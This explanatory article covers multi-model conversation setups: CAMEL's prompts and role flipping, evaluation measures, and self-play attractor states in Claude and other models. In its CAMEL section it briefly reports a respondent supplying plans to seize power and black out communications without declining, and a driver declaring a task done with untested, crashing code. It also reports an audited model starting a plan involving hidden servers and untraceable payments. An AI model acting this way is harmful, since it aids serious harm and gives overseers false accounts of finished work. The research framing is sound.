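# Using One Language Model to Drive a Conversation with Another

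## What does it mean for one language model to drive a conversation with another?

A chat model is a language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text) that its developer has trained further to hold conversations. Usually a person leads the conversation by asking questions, correcting the model, changing the subject and deciding when to stop. A developer can instead have a second model lead and give it a goal, such as looking for faults in the first model or bargaining with it over a price. The model with the goal is the *driver*, and the model it talks to is the *respondent*. The setup is called *self-play* if the two are copies of one model and *mixed-play* if they are different models.

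Setting this up takes little code, and the results often read well at first glance. But over a longer exchange, drivers tend to drift from their goal. They repeat themselves, give in too soon, or start talking as if they were the other model. Some of these problems arise from how conversations are formatted for chat models.

### What a chat model receives

Software sends a chat model a list of messages, and the model writes the next one. Each message has a label, "user" if it came from the person and "assistant" if it is one of the model's own earlier replies. The *system prompt* comes before these messages and gives the model standing instructions, such as to act as a travel agent and write in French. A *turn* is one message by one of the two models.

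The model keeps no memory of its own between messages. By default, the software resends the whole history with every request, according to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. That history has to fit in the *context window*, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while it writes, including the reply. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A phone call of twenty short messages fills well under one per cent of that, so a driver that loses its goal in such a call has not run out of room. Anthropic warns, though, that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows.

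Developers train these models to write one side of a conversation. Anthropic trains its models to work with alternating user and assistant turns and to write the assistant's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the model as designed to play only one participant, the assistant. (The October 2026 edition calls the model "GPT" instead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.) The model is trained to use its turns to answer the user. A driver has to use those same turns to do the user's part, which means opening the conversation, noticing when an answer falls short, pressing the point and deciding when to stop.

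### The loop and its labels

The two models have no direct connection. An ordinary program stands between them, holds a separate message list for each, and repeats five steps:

1. The program sends the driver its list, and the driver writes a message.
2. The program adds this message to both lists, under "assistant" in the driver's list and under "user" in the respondent's.
3. The program sends the respondent its list, and the respondent writes an answer.
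4. The program adds the answer to both lists, this time under "assistant" in the respondent's list and under "user" in the driver's.
5. The program checks its *stopping rule*, a condition that ends the conversation, such as a maximum number of turns or a signal from one of the models. If the condition does not hold, the program goes back to the first step.

The chat format requires the labels to be reversed in the second and fourth steps. A chat model writes the next "assistant" message, so in the record each model receives, its own earlier messages must be labeled "assistant" and its partner's "user". Nothing in the format shows that this "user" is another model. OpenAI notes that a model running inside a developer's application has no way to detect whether there is an end user other than the developer.

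The labels also determine whose instructions take priority. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, a model should honour a user's requests unless they conflict with instructions from the developer or OpenAI, while the model's own earlier messages carry no authority. A request from the respondent therefore has the authority of a user's request to the driver. If it plainly conflicts with the driver's goal, the goal takes priority because the developer wrote it. But many of the respondent's requests won't plainly conflict with any instruction, and in those cases the format encourages the driver to comply.

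The program controls what passes between the models. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, and passed only the text of the messages between them. Neither model could see the other's reasoning, database results or private scoring table. Either model could end the conversation with a command. The researchers counted everything a model did to produce one message as a single turn, which could include up to ten calls to the language model.

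### A dental appointment from both sides

In this invented example, the driver plays a patient who must move an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday and must refuse any fee, and the respondent plays the receptionist. Each row below contains one text, and the two columns on the right show its label in each model's list.

| Text | Driver's list | Respondent's list |
|---|---|---|
| You are Ana Ruiz, a patient with a dental appointment on Tuesday at 10:00. Move it to Thursday. Refuse any fee. Write only what the patient says. | system | absent |
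| You are the receptionist of a dental practice. Thursday at 15:30 is free. A change at short notice costs $25. You may waive the fee once. | absent | system |
| The call has connected. Speak first. | user | absent |
| Hello, this is Ana Ruiz. I need to move my Tuesday appointment to Thursday. | assistant | user |
| Thursday at 15:30 is free. There is a $25 fee for the change. Shall I book it? | user | assistant |
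| The time suits me, but I won't pay a fee for moving it. | assistant | user |
| I can waive it this once. Your new time is Thursday at 15:30, free of charge. | user | assistant |

The third row is needed because the driver has to speak first, and a chat model needs a message to respond to. Anthropic tells developers to end the message list with a user message, and its current models reject a list that ends with an assistant message. The program therefore supplies a cue that neither party wrote. It could also have supplied the receptionist's greeting, since developers may write earlier "assistant" messages themselves. The model then continues from text it didn't generate.

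In the fifth row, the driver risks slipping into its usual job as an assistant. On its side of the conversation, a user has just asked the assistant a friendly question, and an obliging driver says yes and pays the $25. A driver that slips further might reply that it has put the appointment down for Thursday and ask whether it can help with anything else, as the receptionist would. Shekkizhar and colleagues print a real conversation of this kind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, booking a room for a guest, told the hotel's agent "I've saved that offer for you" and offered further assistance. The hotel's agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did not remark on this and confirmed the booking. Both models are now several generations old.

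### Four settings

Conversations between models differ in the goals each model is given. In the simplest setting, the two models work on a shared task: the driver breaks the work into instructions and the respondent carries them out, as in CAMEL, a role-playing system from 2023. Neither role requires hiding anything from the other, and if the conversation goes badly, the task is done poorly or not at all.

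The dental call belongs to a different setting, two parties with private goals. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe it as a partially observable stochastic game, that is, a game in which each player knows only part of the situation and chance affects what happens. They write each agent as a bundle (*I*, *O*, *T*, *U*, π): an identity, an objective, a set of tools, a utility function that scores the outcome, and a policy, which is the language model itself. At turn *t* the agent's message is

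*m*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *m*ₜ₋₁),

where *m*ₜ₋₁ is the partner's last message and *s*ₜ is the agent's private state: its identity, its copy of the history, its reasoning and what its tools have returned. The identity, the objective and the scoring all go into the system prompt. In the hotel version the guest's agent loses a point for every dollar above its budget and gains one for every dollar below. The hotel's agent gains a tenth of a point per dollar of profit and ten points for any booking at all. Breakfast is worth three points to the guest and at least one to the hotel. The two sides therefore pull against each other on price and can still both gain from a deal, which makes giving way hard to judge from outside: a concession may be good bargaining, or the driver may simply have stopped bargaining.

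In a debate, two models argue opposite answers to one question, often before a judge. A debater can reasonably concede to a better argument, but conceding only for the sake of agreement defeats the purpose of the debate.

In the remaining setting, the models talk without a goal. The program supplies at most an opening line and lets them continue. Neither model has a task, so any pattern the conversation settles into comes from the models and the opening.

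People use these arrangements for four main purposes. Developers test an assistant by having a driver play its customers, since a simulated customer costs less than a person and can present the same problem to every new version. They also train models on transcripts of conversations between other models. Companies are trying out models that bargain for a buyer or a seller. Auditors have a driver question a respondent over many turns to find behaviour that a single question would not reveal.

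### Before language models

People connected conversational programs to each other long before they did so with language models. In September 1972 PARRY, a Stanford program that imitated a paranoid patient, talked with DOCTOR, a version of the ELIZA program that played a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* explains that the program replied using rules triggered by key words in the input. In the transcript published in Cerf's *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (1973), PARRY mentions six times that it went to the races and complains that DOCTOR keeps asking the same things. For a class demonstration in 2011, two Cornell students connected two laptops to the chatbot Cleverbot and started the conversation with "Hi" (Steele, *Chatty robots go viral on YouTube*, 2011). In the extract reproduced in Techdirt's *Pure Awesomeness* (2011), the two copies are soon arguing about which of them said what.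 Drivers with a real goal came from research on dialogue systems. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated user that wanted, for example, the phone number of a central bar serving beer, and that kept a stack of things still to say. When the system offered a wine bar, the simulator put a correction on top of the stack. A system trained with this simulator later completed 145 of 160 tasks with real people.

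Such a simulator was very unlikely to lose its goal, because the goal was stored in a data structure that the partner's words could change only through a few defined operations. A driver made from a language model usually has its goal as text, in the same context window as everything the partner has written.

### Three measures of success

The older research also defined success strictly. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, simulated a customer who wanted cinema tickets, and counted a conversation as a success only if the booking system answered all the customer's questions and booked the right tickets within the turn limit. An evaluator can also measure separately whether the task was finished and whether the driver got what its instructions asked for. Shekkizhar and colleagues count a run as complete once a transaction goes through, on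 whatever terms. By that count 93.2% of their runs succeeded, but in many of those one of the models had taken on its partner's role, so whether each model kept its role is a third thing to measure.

The dental call can go wrong on any one of the three while the other two look fine. If the patient accepts the $25 fee, the appointment moves and the patient still sounds like a patient, but the driver has broken the ban on fees. If the practice insists on the fee and the patient hangs up, the driver has obeyed the ban and kept its role, but the appointment stays on Tuesday and the task is unfinished. How to score this is partly a matter of convention. In a similar case, where no film met the customer's wishes and the system correctly said so, Li and colleagues counted the conversation as a failure because nobody had booked a ticket. Finally, the driver might write that it can waive the fee and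 offer Thursday at 15:30, and the receptionist might agree. The practice's calendar would then show the right appointment, even though the driver had started playing the receptionist instead of the patient.

Shekkizhar and colleagues saw a case much like this last one in their car sales. The dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a car and another $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied as if it were the seller, "I can include the backup camera for you", and named a total of $35,000. The dealer's agent accepted, so the buyer saved $1,000 even though its agent had lost its role.

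The reverse also occurs. In another of their hotel conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 bargained as a guest throughout and settled at $175 a night with breakfast. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the guest's agent that began to talk like hotel staff, settled at $160 with late checkout. The guest's prompt printed in the paper sets a limit of $150. If both conversations used that prompt, both drivers overspent, and Claude gets −17 points and Gemini −2 under its scoring table, even though only Claude kept its role.

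Checking the first measure requires looking at the booking record, and checking the second requires comparing the final terms with the system prompt. The third requires reading the conversation, and when there are thousands of conversations, the reader is usually an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades transcripts. How much the third measure matters depends on the use. A person whose agent has bought a car may not care how it talked, as long as the price is right. A developer testing a receptionist has to care, because if the simulated patient starts acting like a receptionist, the conversation no longer shows how the receptionist being tested treats patients.

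## How did the first role-playing system keep two chatbots on a task?

By 2023 chat models could work through long and complicated jobs if someone who knew the field kept telling them what to do next. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person with no trading experience who wants a chat model to write a trading program but doesn't know what to ask for. The team, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, built CAMEL so that a second chat model would give the instructions instead.

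CAMEL calls the driver the "AI user" and the respondent the "AI assistant". Both were copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, so the conversation was self-play.

### From a rough idea to a series of instructions

A person supplies an idea and a role for each model. In the main example, the idea is a stock-trading bot, the driver plays a stock trader and the respondent plays a Python programmer. Before the models talk, another agent, the *task specifier*, rewrites the idea. It is prompted to make the task more specific, be imaginative and stay within a word limit. In the trading example, it proposed a program that monitors social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades on the result.

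Li and colleagues added this step because chat models usually need a concrete task, which someone outside the field may find hard to write. But the specifier can add details that nobody asked for, as it did here with social media. Both models then treat the specifier's version as the goal, so they can follow it faithfully and still produce something the person with the idea did not want.

The conversation then runs in pairs of one instruction and one solution. Write *I*ₜ for the driver's instruction at step *t*, *S*ₜ for the respondent's solution, and *M*ₜ for the record of all pairs so far:

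*M*ₜ = {(*I*₀, *S*₀), …, (*I*ₜ, *S*ₜ)}

The driver *U* reads the whole record and writes the next instruction. The respondent *A* reads the record and the new instruction and writes a solution, and the program adds the new pair to the record:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ)

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {(*I*ₜ₊₁, *S*ₜ₊₁)}

The driver needs no fixed plan because it can work out each step from the task and what has already happened. In the trading example, it first told the programmer to install some software libraries, then to import them, then to set up access to Twitter. Several messages later, it asked for a function that would report a share's price and the mood of the latest tweet about it. The programmer built this from three functions it had already written.

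In the same equations, no pair ever leaves the record, so a mistake can last because both models reread it before every later message. Li and colleagues wrote prompts only for the start of the session, after which the two models prompt each other, an approach they call *inception prompting*. They also describe an optional critic, a person or another model that chooses between several proposed messages. Their main experiments didn't use a critic, so only the system prompts and the rules for ending the conversation could keep the models on the task.

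### Four ways to fail

To produce conversations in bulk, Li and colleagues had a language model generate 50 roles for the driver, 50 for the respondent and ten tasks for each pair of roles. They named the resulting 25,000 conversations AI Society. These conversations contained all four kinds of failure that they had seen in early trials.

Role flipping typically began when the respondent gave an instruction instead of carrying one out. In a conversation about checking translations, the driver asked for access to a folder of documents, and the respondent told the driver to provide the first document for review. By the third message, the driver had taken on the role of assistant, apologising that "as an AI language model" it could not see the documents and offering advice on grammar and spelling.

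Some respondents sent the instruction back instead of a solution. When one driver told the respondent to create an exercise to help actors take direction, it wrote "Sure, here's an exercise" and then copied out the instruction. Others promised a solution without giving one. Li and colleagues call these *flake replies*, and they often start with "I will". When one driver asked for a script that generates every possible combination of inputs for an application, the respondent replied only that it would write one.

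Some pairs also got stuck thanking each other and saying goodbye over and over. In one exchange, the respondent wrote "It seems like we are stuck in a loop" and asked whether it could help with anything else. The driver said no and wished it a great day, and the goodbyes resumed. Recognising the loop did not help because neither model could end the conversation, and the program kept prompting them for another message.

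Apart from the goodbyes, the respondent starts the trouble in these examples. But the driver also stopped leading when it continued without the promised script. A person in its place would have pointed out that the script was missing and asked for it again.

### The prompts, clause by clause

Li and colleagues wrote each system prompt in the partner's voice. For the trading bot, the respondent's prompt opens with "Never forget you are a Python Programmer and I am a Stock Trader", and the driver's prompt has the roles the other way round. Each model thus learns its own role and its partner's in one sentence. The other main clauses are these:

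| Clause | Who receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Never flip roles!" The respondent's prompt adds "Never instruct me!" and the driver's adds "You will always instruct me." | both | Prevent role flipping, in which respondents had taken control and drivers had obeyed them |
| The driver gives one instruction at a time. | both | Keep one solution to each instruction |
| The respondent honestly declines what it cannot do for physical, moral or legal reasons, and explains why. | both | Prevent harmful, false or misleading answers |
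| Start with "Solution:" and be specific. | respondent | Prevent empty promises and departures from the format |
| End with "Next request." | respondent | Keep the conversation going |
| Write only an instruction, with or without an accompanying input. | driver | Make the transcripts easy to use as training data |
| Keep instructing until the task is complete, then send only an end-of-task marker. | driver | Prevent endless thanks and goodbyes |

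The purpose of the one-instruction rule has to be inferred from the equations, which pair each instruction with a solution. A driver that sent its whole plan in one message would also have few instructions left to give. No clause deals directly with repeated instructions. The closest one requires a solution that "appropriately completes the requested instruction".

The driver can end the conversation by writing the end-of-task marker, a fixed string that the program looks for. The driver's prompt forbids it from writing the marker until the respondent has solved the task.

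Li and colleagues also considered it crucial that the respondent ask no questions, since a question can start a role flip. Their prompt for programming tasks bans questions and requires the simple present tense, which rules out "I will". The drawback of banning questions is that the respondent has to guess what an unclear instruction means.

The clause about declining failed in at least one published conversation. The driver played an artificial general intelligence, the respondent played a hacker, and the task was to black out the world's communications and seize power. The respondent never declined and kept supplying plans until the conversation reached its length limit.

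### How the conversations ended

A model can ignore a prompt, so the program also applies five stopping rules:

1. The driver gives no instruction for three rounds.
2. The respondent gives the driver an instruction.
3. The driver sends the end-of-task marker.
4. Either model reaches its token limit.
5. The conversation reaches 40 messages.

The cap is meant to control cost. Each model rereads the history before it writes, so the cost grows with the square of the conversation's length. If every message has 100 tokens, the models read 19,000 tokens of earlier messages in a 20-message conversation and 78,000 in a 40-message one. Without a cap, two models that failed to end their conversation could keep thanking each other until they reached the token limit. The team estimated that this might take thousands of requests and cost hundreds of dollars.

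Only the end-of-task marker counts as success, and the program doesn't check whether the task is actually done when the driver outputs it. In the trading bot example, the driver marked the task as done although neither model had run the code, which had a serious bug. The respondent had given two different functions the same name, so in the assembled program the second would replace the first, and the bot would crash, at the latest, when it first tried to decide on a trade.

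Conversations in AI Society most often ended because the respondent had given an instruction, which "Never instruct me!" forbids. In a second collection, on programming tasks, most conversations reached the token limit because code uses many tokens. Few conversations in either collection reached 40 messages.

The team then tested the prompt without the "Solution:" and "Next request." clauses. Considerably more conversations ended with the end-of-task marker, and fewer ended because the respondent gave an instruction, but empty promises became much more frequent. The same happened when the team kept the clauses and added a planner, which split the task into smaller steps beforehand and showed them to both models. So the fixed format reduced empty promises, but it seems to have made role reversals more likely, perhaps because "Next request." is itself a small order to the driver.

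### Did people prefer the result?

Li and colleagues compared CAMEL with a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo on 100 tasks drawn at random from AI Society. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, turned each CAMEL conversation into one final solution. People then compared this solution with the single answer, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a draw. Of 453 responses, 76.3% favoured CAMEL, 10.4% favoured the single answer and 13.3% were draws. With GPT-4 as the judge, CAMEL won 73% of the same comparisons and lost 23%. On 100 programming tasks, which only GPT-4 judged, it won 76% and lost 24%.

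These margins are large, but the comparison was uneven because GPT-4 wrote up only the solutions that came from conversations. The team had sensible reasons for using GPT-4, since it could take in longer text and its rewriting kept a solution's format from revealing its origin. But voters were comparing a stronger model's edit of a long conversation with a weaker model's unedited first attempt. GPT-4 could have rewritten the single answers too, but the team does not report such a test. GPT-4's own verdicts add little independent support because it was grading solutions it had written up.

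CAMEL also had many more messages to work with. A fairer comparison would have been with one copy of gpt-3.5-turbo that was simply asked to continue or improve its answer for as many messages as the CAMEL pair used. If that had done equally well, the gain would have come from the extra work, and the two roles would have been unnecessary.

Length may also have influenced the votes. In one published comparison, a filmmaker needs a tool that analyses complex footage and suggests the best cuts. The single answer lists six general steps. CAMEL's solution fills more than a page with working instructions and code to split a video into frames, join frames into a video and track faces. It looks far more useful, but none of the code suggests a cut. Voters were told to consider comprehensiveness, among other things, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer longer answers even when they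 are not the best.

Choices of this kind can change which method looks best. *MASLab* (2025), which brought more than 20 methods for combining language models into one codebase, found that their ranking could change substantially depending on how they were evaluated. The CAMEL vote does support the claim that a driver can get much more material out of gpt-3.5-turbo than a single question does. It doesn't show whether the two models kept their roles, because the voters never saw the conversations, and a conversation that broke off in a role reversal could still yield the winning solution.

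### Counting the flips

In *Under the Surface* (2024), Das, de Langis and colleagues at the University of Minnesota made the first detailed count of role flipping in these conversations. They searched the AI Society transcripts for the two words that the prompts prescribe, and counted a flip if the driver's message contained "Solution:" or the respondent's contained "Instruction:". A message with both words did not count as a flip. They called a message with neither word an "interruption", which was often an apology or brief praise.

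By this method, 2.94% of the conversations contained a flip, or about 735 of the 25,000. Flips were rare in the first six messages. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole collection, and Das and colleagues suggest that the model became less able to keep its role as the conversation grew. The difference in length is weak evidence for this, because long conversations would contain more flips even if every message carried the same small risk. The rarity of early flips is better evidence, since a constant risk would produce at least as many first flips in the first six messages as in any later six.

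Interruptions occurred in about a quarter of all conversations. Of those conversations, 8.22% also contained a flip, compared with about 1.1% of conversations without an interruption (calculated from the published percentages). When a conversation had both, the interruption came first in 88.8% of cases. Das and colleagues therefore suspect that confusing replies from the respondent push the driver out of its role, although a difficult task could also cause both the interruption and the flip.

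One of their transcripts fits the suspicion well. The driver, an accountant, told the respondent, an actor, to enter some expenses into accounting software. The actor promised to do it, though it had no software. The accountant apologised, said there had been an error and asked for the last instruction again. The actor repeated it. The accountant then wrote "Solution: I will enter all the expenses" and continued with the actor's earlier promise, almost word for word.

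In another transcript, the flip came in the fifth message without any interruption. The driver, a social media manager, copied the zoologist's list of guest speakers as its own solution. The zoologist went on to the next part of the task unprompted, and the manager was giving instructions again one message later. So a flip doesn't necessarily end the driver's control, at least if the respondent can move on to the next step.

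Flip rates also differed up to tenfold between the driver's occupations, for example between web developer and accountant, and conversation length did not explain this. But each occupation appeared in only 500 conversations, and the average occupation had about 15 flips, so some of the spread must be chance.

The driver made every role flip in this count. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that AI Society conversations ended most often because the respondent had given an instruction. The stopping rule may explain the discrepancy. If the program ended a conversation at the respondent's first instruction and did not save that message, the flip would be missing from the transcript. The count also misses role changes made in free prose, because the search covered only two words. For both reasons, 2.94% probably understates the overall rate of role flipping.

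### CAMEL since then

Developers can still use these prompts. CAMEL-AI's *Societies*, part of the documentation for its open-source library, lists built-in rules that include the ban on flipping roles and the phrases "Solution:" and "Next request." Its sample program allows 50 rounds, with one message from each model per round, and checks for the same end-of-task marker. The documentation advises developers to monitor for infinite loops. It also advertises "zero-role-flip" collaboration, but neither the 2023 nor the 2024 results support that claim, and Shekkizhar and colleagues saw much newer models take on their partner's role under other prompts.

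Researchers still use CAMEL as a standard example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to illustrate pairs of models with complementary roles. *MASBench* (2026) tested it with four models on tasks in which each agent sees only part of the information. CAMEL scored 40 on scheduling with the best model and under 7 with two others. AgentVerse, another multi-model system, generally exchanged less text than CAMEL and did better in most of the scheduling tests, but CAMEL did better in most of the games.

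## What happens when two models talk for a long time without a task?

The CAMEL pairs that got stuck saying goodbye had no work left to do. Other researchers have created this situation on purpose by letting two models talk for dozens of messages without a task. The transcripts show what each model does by default in a long conversation, and a driver may well do the same once it loses track of its goal.

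Most of these conversations settle into a narrow pattern and stay there. A pattern that conversations reach from many different openings is called an *attractor*. The pattern depends largely on the model, and it has changed from one generation of models to the next.

### Plain repetition

In the simplest case, the models end up repeating the same words. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) paired Mistral Nemo Base with Llama 2 13B. Both are *base models*, trained to continue text but not to hold conversations.

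The models had no system prompt and no roles. Each of the 50 conversations started from one sentence, with ten sentences each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o. The Mistral model continued the sentence by at most 50 tokens, the Llama model continued the Mistral model's text, and they alternated until they had written 50 messages. (The study counts two messages as one turn, so it speaks of 25 turns.)

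The team read the transcripts and found that 35 of the 50 had fallen into repetition. One conversation began with a sentence about train stations at night and moved on to coffee shops. Soon the models were listing places they liked to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office, the local library. Repetition began early in some conversations and near the end in others, and it usually continued once it started. The other 15 never looped, but some wandered far from the opening sentence or switched to computer code or lists of numbers.

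Maiti and colleagues also measured how much each message differed from the one before. Their clearest measure used *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings *s*₁ and *s*₂, the cosine distance is

*D* = 1 − (*s*₁ · *s*₂) / (‖*s*₁‖ ‖*s*₂‖),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. In most of the conversations that collapsed, this distance dropped sharply and stayed low. A second measure, the Jaccard distance, looks only at vocabulary. It is 1 minus the number of words two messages share, divided by the number of different words in both together. "I like the local bank" and "I like the local library" share four words out of six, so their distance is one third. The other two measures tracked shared phrases and changes in how well each message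 followed from the last.

A program then marked a conversation as repetitive if the distance stayed below a cutoff for three messages in a row. The team chose the cutoffs to match its own reading of the transcripts, so the program's results don't independently confirm the figure of 35.

That figure is weak evidence about current chat models. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Mistral Nemo from 2024. More importantly, each model received only its partner's last message, which was at most about 50 tokens long, whereas a chat model normally still has the original subject in its context. If a message made its own repetition likely, nothing else in the input could lead the models away from it.

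### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Chat models with the full history can also get stuck, though often in more elaborate patterns. The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. A *system card* is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them little more than a line such as "You have complete freedom".

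In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and many contained Sanskrit words, messages made of emoji, or blank space standing for silence. One printed conversation opens with a polite suggestion to compare experiences as AI models. Near the end, one copy sends a folded-hands emoji and the word "Silence", and the other answers "Perfect stillness".

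Anthropic gives the 90% figure only for the shift to discussing consciousness, though later accounts sometimes apply it to the whole progression. For the later stages, the card gives word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one, 54 times on average. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, but one of those contained it 2,725 times.

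Anthropic called the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training for it. The company had also seen it in other Claude models.

When the copies could end the conversation, they still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they stopped after about seven turns, usually before any of the spiritual material. So the later stages resulted partly from the experiment's design, which, like CAMEL's, kept the conversation going after it had come to a natural end.

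Claude Opus 4 sometimes entered the same state even when it had a task. In automated tests where Anthropic gave it a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one, this happened within 50 turns about 13% of the time. In the printed example, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began with a plan involving hidden servers and untraceable payments. Later it wrote that understanding the system had fulfilled the system's purpose, and it finished with lines such as "The wordless word is spoken." The excerpt contains only Claude's messages, so it doesn't show whether the auditor tried to bring the conversation back to the plan.

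These tests are closer to a driver's work than the free conversations are, because one side had a definite aim. If the auditor was testing how Claude would carry out a harmful plan, the rest of such a conversation was useless. The 13% can't be compared directly with the figures for free conversation because the prompts and lengths were different.

### How the pattern changed in later Claude models

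Anthropic later ran the experiment on several of its models and published the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model held 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, after being told in various wordings that it could act freely.

The most common topics changed from model to model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. In 46% of its conversations, Opus 4.6 talked mostly about how the exchange was a performance. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on its uncertainty about its own experiences, and it most often opened by asking the other copy how it felt.

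The endings also changed. The bliss pattern ended 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, but none from the 4.5 generation onwards. The 32% is hard to compare with the earlier results for Opus 4 because the later analysis counts only endings in capital-letter affirmations, infinity signs and festive emoji, and puts exchanges of blank space in a separate group. Among later models, 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's dwindled to exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in a circular discussion of why they could not end.

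In one of these, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to end the conversation. One said it would not answer if the other sent another symbol. The other thanked it and agreed to end there, but the goodbyes continued. Neither copy could have kept such a promise, because the program kept prompting them for messages.

Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together but dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic describes these models as generally lacking direction when nobody outside gives them an objective. For a driver, this suggests that an aim mentioned once, early in the conversation, won't last long.

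The bliss pattern may seem to have disappeared partly because of how Anthropic tested for it. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) compared conversations between two copies of a model with monologues by a single copy. Claude Opus 4.5 showed spiritual behaviour in 5% of the conversations and 98% of the monologues. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and models from other developers showed similar increases. The rate in these monologues fell to 12.5% with Opus 4.7 and 3.5% with Opus 4.8, but other kinds of monologue still brought the behaviour out, including one that offered the model a menu of topics. A low rate in one setting is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost a habit. The monologues also show that a model can produce spiritual language without a second model encouraging it.

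Another Anthropic test supports this. A user sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", again and again. The model commented on the repetition for about seven turns, then usually started something such as a serial story or a newsletter and developed it for 50 to 100 turns. In one transcript, eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia fought a villain named Lord Bye-ron. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a bare "hi". The conversation grew and collapsed even though the user contributed no ideas.

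According to Korpman, Anthropic has continued to repeat the self-play test on its models, up to Claude Fable 5.1, although the *System Card* (2026) for that model no longer gives the subject its own section.

### Other developers' models

An informal survey posted in February 2026 covered the same kind of conversation with models from many developers. In each conversation, two copies of the same model exchanged messages for 30 turns. Both had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the conversation began with one of five lines, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want."

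OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to build procedures. In one conversation, two copies of the model drafted repeated versions of a "Growth Contract", a plan for someone's career. One asked for the person's job, field and constraints. The other replied that it had no job and needed the same details from its partner. The first copy then made up an engineer, and they continued planning. Both copies were acting as assistants, and neither had the needs a user would bring.

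Even a concrete subject didn't prevent this. In another conversation, the opening line told GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing. Each copy asked what kind of climbing the other did and offered to tailor some advice. They moved on to climbing gyms' difficulty ratings, then to short replies a person might use in an argument about ratings. By the end they were sending each other the same two lines, "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale". A system prompt that banned frameworks and procedures only delayed the habit.

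The Claude models spent much of their time on goodbyes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 discussed self-awareness for several turns, agreed that the conversation had reached a natural end, and sent each other empty messages. One then remarked that exchanging silence was also a loop, and both said goodbye again. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, drifted into wordplay, with mock-scientific compounds such as "GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS".

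When the survey paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok, the two models invented a colour called "synchroil", then wrote a covenant and performed a ceremony in its honour. Claude eventually pointed out that they were only elaborating on their own earlier messages and suggested stopping. Grok agreed in the same ornate style, and the two then exchanged rows of identical symbols. As in CAMEL, the loop continued after a model had noticed it.

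Mixed pairs may still repeat themselves less than pairs of copies do. A reader of the survey compressed the transcript files to measure repetition, since repetitive text shrinks more. Files in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast talked to a copy of itself shrank to between a tenth and a fifteenth of their size, while files from mixed pairs shrank only to about a quarter or a third. The comparison is rough, because longer files usually compress better and the difference could come partly from the number of conversations in each file.

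In the runs most relevant to drivers, one copy played a human user. At first the conversations were ordinary, with the user asking for help and the other copy giving it. Grok, as a bored office worker, asked about pivot tables and got sensible steps. Several turns later the "user" was writing at length in capital letters about fantasy football, a video game, beer and synthesiser music, and the assistant was replying in the same style. Claude's version of the user thanked the assistant and left, then came back for more hearts and farewells, and finally described itself closing the laptop. In both cases the model playing the user had a role but no task, and the role alone did not keep the conversation on a subject.

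The survey provides a useful range of examples, but it has too few conversations to estimate rates. Most models had only five, one for each opening line. One reader noticed that the copies of Opus 4.5 seemed to know from the start that they were two AI models, although the stated system prompt doesn't include this information. The reader suspected that those runs had used a different prompt. Another objected that all five openings sound like invitations to free association, which could encourage mystical talk. The climbing conversation answers this objection only for GPT-5.2.

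### Measuring how two different models affect each other

The driver is often a different model from the one it talks to, so it matters which of the two adapts to the other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured this in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial social and policy topics. One model supported a proposition and the other opposed it. Each model's system prompt contained a few arguments for its side. A neutral statement of the topic opened the debate, and the models did not have to reach a result.

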